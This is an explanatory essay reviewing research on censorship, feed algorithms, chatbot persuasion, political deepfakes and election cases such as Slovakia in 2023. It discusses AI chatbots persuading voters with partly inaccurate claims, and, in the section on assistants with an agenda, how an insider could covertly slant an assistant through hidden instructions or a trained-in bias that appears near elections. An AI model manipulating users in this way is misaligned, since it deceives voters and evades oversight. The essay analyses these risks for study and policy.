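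Anyone determined enough can get through China's firewall, and Roberts thinks this is much of its strength. Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes her view that friction acts as a tax on information, imposed through small inconveniences. A student who hits a slow page or a missing search result will usually click on something else, and may not realise that anyone interfered. In an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts said that friction and flooding both reroute people without making the censorship obvious. A harsh ban shows people that there is something worth finding. In *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), she argued that people resist censorship when they know about it, have a reason to look for the information and have the means to get round the block. Friction works mainly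 by keeping people unaware of the censorship, and distraction by weakening their reason to look.

Sudden censorship undoes this. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that when a government abruptly blocks something people are used to having, many of them learn to get round the block, and the same tools give them access to everything else that is blocked. Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes new users starting with pictures of pop stars and quickly moving on to banned political sites. Crises have a similar effect because people want information badly enough to put up with the inconvenience. If the platform owner in Orlow's race deleted her denial, her supporters would share screenshots of the deletion, whereas many of them would never know she had answered if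 he let it load slowly and sink down the feed.

The Chinese government floods social media with fabricated posts that avoid arguing with sceptics and change the subject instead. Most observers had assumed that the posts argued the government's case, and had long suspected the government of hiring as many as two million people to write them under false names. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, identified the posts and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million a year. King told the Harvard Gazette that the posts are meant to draw attention away from topics connected with real or possible collective action. The estimate could be well off because the activity is secret, and the study does not measure how many readers the posts distracted. Still, a government with great resources and years of practice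 seems to have decided that distracting people works better than trying to persuade them.

### What carries over to AI-generated media

Rival sources should matter for AI-generated media too. Fox won over fewer voters where people had more channels, and NTV had less influence on people who had other news. But a rival source protects only the people who use it, as the Fox viewers and the Chinese students show. Someone who controls most of what people see may therefore not need to ban the rest. He can make it tedious to find, or buy it, as the Peruvian government did by bribing television channels.

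AI mainly makes this kind of control easier, and does less to make any one message more powerful. A language model could write posts in the volume that China uses to crowd out other content. It could also make single posts harder to reach, where a censor once had to slow down a whole website.

The vote gains carry over less well, and they probably overstate what the firm could achieve with its four thousand fake accounts. People chose Fox and NTV, knew what they were watching and came back daily for years. An anonymous account has no such relationship with its readers, so a persuasion rate of 3% to 8% is more likely an upper limit for it than an average. A chatbot that holds long personal conversations could be an exception.

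The influence of platform owners is harder to estimate. In an open television market, viewers who dislike a channel's slant switch to another, which is a large part of why slanted news has limited reach. When Martin and Yurukoglu removed that preference from their model, simulated viewers of every political leaning watched Fox, and public opinion as a whole moved to the right. A feed or an assistant that people use for other reasons, such as seeing family photos or drafting emails, is closer to that version of the model than cable television is. But Jun and Lee's bounds apply here too, since the Fox data are uninformative about people who never chose to watch.

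Slant on television is also public, so rival channels could record Fox and criticise it, and political scientists could compare its transcripts with speeches in Congress. When each person gets a different feed, outsiders have no single broadcast to check, which makes slant easier to hide. Researchers also lose the accidental differences in cable and signal coverage that made these studies possible.

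Little of the older evidence concerns fabrication. According to Broockman and Kalla, Fox influenced people largely through what it left out, and the Chinese posts misrepresented who wrote them more than what had happened. The studies give reason to worry about who chooses what a population sees, but no reason to think that the hospital video would do more damage than an equally well-placed selection of true stories about Orlow.

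## Do tilted feeds and chatbots change how people vote?

Researchers who study social media usually have to change people's feeds themselves, because they can't compare places with and without a tilted feed as they can with a cable channel. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found almost no effect on political attitudes. Later experiments on X found effects, and conversations with chatbots have moved opinions even more, at least among people who agreed to have them.

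### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta let outside academics test changes to Facebook and Instagram on users who consented. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. One experiment replaced the usual feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) found that users then spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but less abuse on Facebook. After three months, they did not differ detectably from other users in polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

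Two more experiments had the same result. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) removed reshared posts for three months. Users saw far less political news and learned less of it, but their opinions did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* cut by about a third the posts that 23,377 people saw from sources that shared their politics, and found no measurable change in eight attitudes. Iyer reports some of the researchers' explanations, which are that politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook and that minds are hard to change during a heated presidential election.

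The most drastic test took people off the platforms. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the vote, and the rest $25 to stay away for one week. The effects of the longer break on turnout, polarisation and belief in the election's legitimacy were all close to zero.

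People who left Facebook reported slightly less support for Donald Trump, and Gentzkow told Nieman Lab (2024) that the estimate amounts to about one percentage point of the vote. It missed the significance threshold the team had set in advance, so it may be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, it reflects Facebook in 2020, when both campaigns were spending heavily there, and doesn't show what Facebook could do if its owner were trying to help one of them. The campaigns' advertising apparently had little effect too. In a related experiment, each extra $1,000 a party spent gained it at most 30 net votes, or at least $33 a vote, according to a Cato Institute research brief.

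Meta's involvement complicates these findings. The academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication, but the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Meta had "set the agenda", though he also called the studies rigorous. Their main weakness is probably that almost everyone in them had already used a ranked feed for years.

### Switching X's feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, avoided that problem because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

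Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users to the right. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Overall, their political attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Their party loyalty did not change, and the researchers did not measure votes.

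Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect. Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. Among people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed, even the chronological feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People still follow those accounts after leaving a ranked feed, which would also explain why Meta's users did not change when they lost their ranked feeds.

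This explanation is good, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and each effect is estimated imprecisely (the effect on Republican priorities could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points). These people had also chosen that feed, so they may respond differently from people who never touched the setting. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. Fox News and Nazi radio also worked best on people who were already sympathetic.

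The ranked feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. The tilt may not have been deliberate. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. The ranked posts also had several times as many likes, so a system that looks for popular posts could produce a political tilt by accident. A platform owner who likes that tilt can keep it without changing the system.

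### Reordering posts by what they mean

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built their own ranking of people's X feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, used a language model to score the posts and reordered them within about three seconds. The posts were scored for hostility towards the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved posts expressing these attitudes down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

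People who saw less hostility ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with roughly three years of the long-run growth in American partisan dislike, although both estimates are only just statistically significant. The changes had no measurable effect on how much people used X.

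Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension changing anything. It had typically added only five or six posts a day for the people who saw more hostility. If voters in Orlow's race likewise suspected nothing, the opponent would not need to deceive them to keep a tilted feed secret. However, the experiment measured feelings about a party, and dislike of the other side mostly reinforces a vote someone was going to cast anyway.

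### What a test on one user misses

All these experiments compare people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds didn't, and assume that the two groups don't affect each other. Suppose a platform hides Orlow's denial of the hospital video from one user in a hundred. A nurse in that group doesn't see the denial, but her colleague does and mentions it at lunch, so the measured effect of hiding it is small. If the platform had hidden it from everyone, the colleague couldn't have told her about it.

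Effects that pass between people can be much larger than direct ones. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment in which researchers sent reminders to vote to 61 million Facebook users in 2010. The reminders brought about 60,000 extra people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, so counting only the recipients would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

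A feed can also change who listens to whom, which surveys of individuals won't detect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulates the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, using records of who retweeted which politicians and news outlets. When everyone in the model got a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more sources and audiences overlapped more, in every month simulated. Simulated warnings about misinformation had almost no effect on this. The model covers retweets, not beliefs, and it reproduced the real separation between audiences only moderately well. But it suggests how Meta's chronological feed could have left individuals unchanged and still have changed the debate if everyone had been given it.

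Scaling a tilt up to a whole country can also weaken its effect, because journalists and the losing party have more chances to find it and can answer it on channels the platform doesn't control.

It is also unclear how these effects change over time. Philine Widmer, who worked on the X study, told PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that its effects are small by conventional standards but appeared after only seven weeks, while people use ranked feeds for years. The effect may come mostly in the first weeks, when people find new accounts to follow, and then level off. The eight-week test of a chatbot with a hidden agenda found no clear growth in its effect from week to week. The example of Fox News suggests that daily exposure can at least sustain its effect for years. None of the feed experiments ran for longer than about three months, so nobody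 knows whether the effects of feeds keep growing or level off.

### Chatbots that argue

A feed mostly chooses among posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes to one person and replies to them. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published a large study of how talking with a chatbot affects political views.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people exchange a few messages with a chatbot that argued for a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that in the American experiment, which had more than 2,300 participants, a bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the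 effect usually measured for political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposition supporters reached 10 points, according to The Star (2025). About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Participants in the study also reported how they meant to vote. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* quotes a report that one in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking to the pro-Harris bot. For the pro-Trump bot it was one in 35, and in Canada and Poland it was roughly one in ten. As persuasion rates, the American figures are about 5% and 3%, close to the lower estimates for Fox News, though the Fox estimates are based on actual votes and not on stated intentions. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect".

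The *Science* study tried to find out why chatbots persuade. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. On average a conversation moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the models, with these results:

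| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive of a dozen or more draft replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

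Personal data helped least, though it is what people have worried about most since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the first row of the table. The British study was large enough to detect a difference that a smaller one would miss.

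Persuasiveness didn't depend only on a model's size. Two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because its developer had changed the later stages of training, a larger difference than a hundredfold increase in computing power would be expected to make. With a second model choosing its replies, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people as well as the older GPT-4o did. Orlow's opponent could therefore get a capable persuader without the help of a leading AI company. The experts whom AI out-persuaded in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included four world debating champions.

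### What happened to the truth

The models persuaded people by making many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move people by 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5. That combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

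The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers instructed one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 22 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones. Lin and colleagues, quoted by King's College London, similarly found no real advantage in trying to mislead. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that Lin and colleagues' bots nevertheless made less accurate claims when they argued for right-wing positions, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

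So a campaign could use a chatbot to persuade voters without knowingly spreading falsehoods. Such a chatbot would be harder to regulate, and it would make controlling media more like leaking, because leakers also choose which true things voters hear.

### Paid volunteers and ordinary voters

The British participants had signed up for a paid survey. They could leave with their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. Voters at home can end a conversation with a chatbot or never start one. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement talked with it.

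Suppose every voter in Orlow's state sees an advertisement for her rival's chatbot, 0.9% of them talk to it, 55% of those don't already support him, and it wins over 5% of that group. By the formula for votes gained, he gains about one vote for every 4,000 voters. Doubling the persuasion rate to the Canadian and Polish level would bring him one for every 2,000. Either gain would be too small to change the result in all but the closest elections.

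A campaign can raise the first number by reaching out to voters, for example with text messages that a chatbot follows up, but it can't easily raise that number to the level of a service people already use every day.

### When the assistant is the one with an agenda

That is why the argument about company insiders deserves more attention than the argument about campaign bots. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey for the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. If one slanted assistant answered that fifth of Orlow's voters and was as persuasive as the bots in the American experiment, about half a point would shift from her to her rival, cutting her two-point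 lead in half.

This estimate is generous because it gives a single company all the voters who use AI, when several companies share them. It also assumes that an assistant posing as neutral can persuade as well as one that openly argues for a candidate. It probably can't argue as hard without revealing its bias, which would make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and did worse with those who thought it was politically biased. On the other hand, someone asking about a county judge or a ballot measure should be easier to sway than someone choosing between Harris and Trump.

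How likely an insider is to slant a chatbot without being caught depends on the method. A company can do it through the standing instructions the chatbot receives before every conversation, but users regularly extract and publish those instructions. A slant trained into the model would be harder to find, particularly if it appeared only near an election, because most outside testing happens before a model's release. Staff would still have to carry out the training or fail to notice it. Users might not help much with detection, since someone who spots a wrong answer usually assumes the chatbot made a mistake.

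Campaigns did not wait for evidence of these effects. By the 2026 midterms, advisers on both sides were trying to influence what chatbots say about candidates. According to Xinhua, the left-wing group Run for Something launched CampSight, a platform that tracks how language models describe candidates and issues and recommends ways to change those descriptions. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studied which sources the models cite most often. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic. These groups can't dictate a chatbot's answers as an insider could, and when both parties work on the same sources, much of the effect should cancel out. A candidate has a better chance of changing the answers in a small local race, where little has been written about either side.

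Campaigns also run their own chatbots, but there seem to be no published estimates yet of how many votes these won in 2026. King's College London expects every side to have such tools soon, so the difference will be in how each campaign uses them, and thinks AI may well decide close contests. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. If Orlow's chatbot tells a nurse that no rural hospital will ever close, the nurse can take a screenshot, which gives Orlow's rival a genuine document to release whenever he likes.

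## What does a political deepfake do to the people who see it?

A political deepfake gives people what looks like proof that a politician said or did a particular thing. To study the effect, researchers show volunteers a fake clip and ask what they believe, how they feel about the politician and sometimes how they would vote. In most of these experiments, a fake scandal hurts its target. The results conflict on whether video does more harm than the same lie in writing, and on whether a correction repairs the damage.

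### Video against text

In the most reassuring study, a deepfake video deceived people about as often as audio or text did. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) surveyed 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020. They worked with a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren to stage invented scandals about her, and placed one in a feed of real news stories about the Democratic primary. Some participants got the scandal as a deepfake video, some as an audio clip and some as text, while others saw a real attack advertisement or no scandal at all. The video deceived 42% of its viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a press release that Washington University in St. Louis issued before the 2024 election.

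The figures on how people felt about Warren are less clear. In an early draft that Nieman Lab quotes, people who saw the video rated her 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw no scandal, and 2.9 points lower than people who read the text. The researchers treated the 2.9-point gap as no difference because chance alone would produce one that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Taken at face value, though, the text lowered her rating by only about 1.6 points, so the video's effect was nearly three times as large. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a fake video and a fake headline hurt a politician equally, though it is good evidence that people believe the video no more readily.

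In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) ran an experiment with 2,085 participants, using fabricated material that tied an innocent politician to a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos substantially damaged people's attitudes and feelings towards the politician and their willingness to vote for him, but the text-only fakes did not. Cheapfakes, which are made with ordinary editing, did this kind of damage as well as deepfakes did. So the extra harm came from video, and AI added nothing obvious except perhaps convenience.

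In an Irish experiment reported in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) tested what an amateur could do by having a first-year undergraduate make deepfakes about Simon Harris, a senior member of the government, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. The 443 participants each saw one invented story among true ones, as text, audio or video. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of those who read the text later falsely remembered the invented event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better video the student made with a paid service. The fakes also made some people less willing to vote for the target, but Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes did not consistently have a stronger effect than plain text.

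Few other experiments compare the formats. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 studies published up to April 2024, only six of which compared deepfakes with another kind of misinformation. Four of the six, including *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024), found no advantage for video in credibility or in planting false memories. The other two found that people rated deepfakes as more credible and vivid. These comparisons cover belief and memory, whereas Dan's result concerns reputation, so both could be right.

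### Believing, disliking and voting

A clip can lower someone's opinion of a politician without convincing them that it is real. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post with a short video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine clip in which she stressed the importance of Christian values. Everyone else saw a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. It accompanied the same genuine clip, a cheapfake that spliced in audio from her other interviews, or a deepfake in which a voice imitator said that Christian refugees were particularly welcome. These are the average answers, on scales from 1 to 7:

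| What people saw | The clip is credible | She favours Christian refugees | She has integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.37 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

People found the deepfake much less credible than any other version. Even so, those who saw it were more likely than those who saw the genuine clip to think that von der Leyen favours Christian refugees, and it was the only version that clearly lowered their opinion of her integrity. The cheapfake was at least as effective at creating this false belief but did not measurably damage people's opinion of her. The effect on belief was narrow, as none of the fakes changed how participants judged three related false statements about the EU.

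Weikmann and colleagues found that the deepfake lowered von der Leyen's integrity score by about half a point. They did not measure voting, and a worse opinion doesn't turn into lost votes at any fixed rate. A loyal supporter of Orlow who lowers her score from 6 to 5.5 still votes for her, while someone who was already wavering may not.

In the Irish experiment, changes in voting intentions did not track belief in the fakes. Hedrih reports that the paid-service video reduced participants' desire to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio clip reduced it by 31%, although the audio produced fewer false memories. The paper's abstract puts the largest drop at 20%. The fakes about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. When asked directly, more than three-quarters of participants could pick out the fake story, but a third also picked a true one.

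These percentages appear to measure how strongly people agreed that they would vote for Harris, so a 23% drop doesn't mean that he lost 23% of his voters. They therefore can't be used in the formula for votes gained. The 9% persuasion rate in the example of Orlow's hospital video is still an assumption, which these experiments neither confirm nor rule out.

### Fact checks and labels

If a clip can make people dislike a politician even when they doubt it, telling them it is fake may not help much. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). In 2021 they questioned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake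 showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that participants found both fakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. A point-by-point fact check immediately after the video made people believe it even less but did not improve the politician's reputation. A warning beforehand, with tips on spotting false news, had almost no effect. The clips did not change participants' politics. Americans who saw the fake video of Pelosi praising the rioters thought less of her but no better of the riot.

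Dan found nearly the opposite, that a journalistic fact check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. The two results may be compatible. Dan's politician was fictitious, according to Weikmann and colleagues, so viewers who learned that the accusation was false had no other reason to think badly of him. Few people believed the Pelosi clip in the first place, so a fact check had little false belief to correct. Most of the harm must have come some other way, perhaps from hearing her say repugnant things. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments also differed in their clips and corrections.

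Labels have a similar weakness. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some first read that the video was a deepfake. For comparison, others watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. The second experiment also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist. These are the shares of people who thought Carter guilty because of what they had seen in the video:

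| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real footage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1% | 65.8% |

With the confession drowned out, the figure was 10.4%. So the specific label roughly halved the deepfake's influence. Among participants who accepted that the video was fake, about half in the first experiment and 45% in the second still relied on it to find Carter guilty. The third experiment, in 2024, used an AI-generated clip of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The specific label cut the share of participants who believed the confession from 87.5% to 56%.

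These numbers probably overstate how stubborn the effect is. Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to judge a character in a story, and viewers don't decide a film villain is innocent because an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they can't rule out this kind of explanation. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

Falsely labelling the real footage a deepfake cut the share of viewers who found Carter guilty by about 24 percentage points, an effect that would suit a politician who wants to disown a genuine confession. The general warning also made people more doubtful of real video without helping them recognise the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings. Earlier research on a well-known fake video of Barack Obama found a similar side effect. Good Authority reports that deceptive versions of the clip convinced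 no more people that he had insulted Donald Trump than a version that revealed the trick did, but they left more people unsure whether what they had seen was real.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares the deepfake with. Researchers who compare the hospital video with no message may report that deepfakes damage candidates, while those who compare it with a written rumour may report that deepfakes add little, and both can be right. Hameleers and Weikmann compared their deepfake with a genuine speech by the same politician, so any benefit she got from the speech counts as harm from the fake.

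KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) describes a Utah Valley University study that got attention before the 2026 midterms. In the study, 632 Americans said how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative, watched one of four videos arguing for or against it, and then voted again. Two of the videos were real and two were fake. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the opinion changes that the real and fake videos caused. This suggests that a campaign could replace a human speaker with a synthetic one without losing much persuasiveness. It doesn't show that either kind of video is powerful, because the study would also have found no difference if neither kind persuaded anyone.

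The quality of the fakes has also changed a lot. The Warren videos date from 2020, and the Pelosi and Buma videos had small visual glitches and used voice actors. In the Irish experiment, using a better, paid tool raised the rate of false memories from 14% to 25%. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* tested 2,215 people on 44 speeches and found that participants were clearly better than chance at telling real from fake, though far from perfect. In the newer Utah study, almost 60% of people who saw a deepfake called it real, compared with only half of those who saw a real video.

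KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026) reports that only 16% of the Utah participants could tell a real video from an imitation. Since half of those who saw a real video identified it correctly, the 16% probably covers only people who saw a fake. The finding is worrying either way, but participants were judging a stranger who discussed an invented ballot measure, and the result may not apply to videos of a governor whom voters have watched for years.

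A forger can make a modest claim that many voters believe or an outrageous one that few believe but that hurts the politician more, at least for a while. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked people to sort real clips from fakes. Only 21% spotted a deepfake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Trump announced his resignation. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 American and Dutch participants, found that a plausible deepfake of a prominent Democrat was much more credible than implausible ones, but that the implausible ones did more damage to the politician.

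Partisanship affects both who believes a deepfake and whose opinion it changes. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the Warren scandal in every format, according to Nieman Lab. But Pelosi and Buma suffered most among their own supporters, while opponents, who already disliked them, barely changed their ratings. Losses among supporters are more useful to a rival, because voters who were never going to support Orlow can't desert her. The small change among opponents also explains why an experiment on a famous, divisive politician may find a small average effect while one on a stranger finds a large one. Participants had never heard of Dan's politician, so nearly all of them could change their minds about him.

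### How long the damage lasts

Most experiments measure the effect within minutes, and none of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed included a longer follow-up. Such experiments could overstate the harm if it fades. They could also miss harm from what psychologists call a sleeper effect, in which a message has a delayed influence because people sometimes remember it after forgetting the reason to doubt it. Murphy and colleagues questioned 300 people again and found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories, but they had already told participants which story was fake, so this is mainly evidence that a proper explanation works.

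The best evidence on how long the harm lasts comes from the Pelosi and Buma experiments. Seeing the clip twice did more damage among Americans, but most of the damage had faded in both countries by the end of the week. Participants saw the clips without a rival campaign repeating them or journalists debunking them, though, and either could change how long the harm lasts. If the effect of the hospital video faded as quickly, releasing it a month before the vote would do Orlow little harm. If it came out in the last few days, she could lose wavering supporters even if her denial reached and convinced them all, because their opinion of her might recover only after they had voted.

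## Have deepfakes changed the result of an election?

Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election. The strongest case is a fake recording released in Slovakia in 2023, two days before a vote, which left no time for its effect to fade. Campaigns have since used synthetic media far more, and by 2026 American campaigns were spending well over $100 million to air it. Foreign governments also ran hidden operations in some of these elections, but the best-known fakes circulated openly.

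### Slovakia, 2023

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 was largely a contest between Robert Fico, who promised to end military support for Ukraine, and Michal Šimečka, who led the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia. Two days before the vote, an audio clip appeared in which Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a well-known journalist. Both quickly said it was fake. But Slovak media may not discuss election news during a "silence period" just before the vote, so the people best placed to debunk the clip had to stay largely quiet while it spread online. The clip shared two advantages with a timed leak, since it sounded like a secret recording and came out when few people had time to check it. Fico's party won about 23% of the vote and Šimečka's about 18%.

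Šimečka's lead in the exit polls, followed by his defeat in the count, points to a fault in the polls, whether or not the clip changed any votes. The lead helped spread the idea that the clip decided the election, but exit polls question people who have already voted. If the clip had turned voters against Šimečka, he would have trailed in the exit polls too. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) suggests that Fico's supporters, who tend to be distrustful, were less willing to talk to pollsters. The same problem has made American polls show swings in support that did not happen.

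The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that the clip cost Šimečka first place. If everyone he lost went to Fico, the two parties would have been level at about 20.5% without the clip, so it would have had to take about one in eight of Šimečka's supporters. If they went to other parties or stayed at home, it would have had to take more than one in five. Not all of his supporters heard it, so the share it turned among those who did would have to be higher still. The clip may also have brought out Fico supporters who would otherwise not have voted, which would lower these figures somewhat, but they would still be very large for one audio clip.

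De Nadal and Jančárik also argue that Fico could draw on plenty of other support. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Pro-Kremlin websites had been encouraging such attitudes since at least 2010. Many Slovaks have a much older sympathy for Russia, and 69% thought refugees from Ukraine were getting preferential treatment.

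This explains why Fico was popular, but it doesn't rule out a late push, because background attitudes can make a race close enough for something small to tip it. De Nadal and Jančárik don't claim the clip had no effect, and they think sceptics may underrate fakes in a country with so little trust in the news, where more people turn to alternative sources. The clip seems to have spread widely on pro-Fico channels on Telegram, a messaging app whose traffic is hard for outsiders to measure. Several prominent politicians shared it, though Fico himself kept quiet. If most of the audience already supported Fico, the clip would have won him few new votes, and its main effect would have been on turnout.

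### The elections of 2024

Countries with nearly half the world's population were due to vote in 2024, and many commentators expected more cases like Slovakia's. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked this expectation against WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases.

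Improving campaign material was the most common non-deceptive use, with 19 cases. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and openly had a clone of his voice read them to voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from government retaliation. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, appeared as a likeable cartoon avatar and won the presidency. The avatar made no false claim, so a count of deceptive fakes leaves it out, even though softening the image of a man with that record is a political gain.

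Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the 39 deceptive cases. In one case, in January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and it would have worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them. The US Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million.

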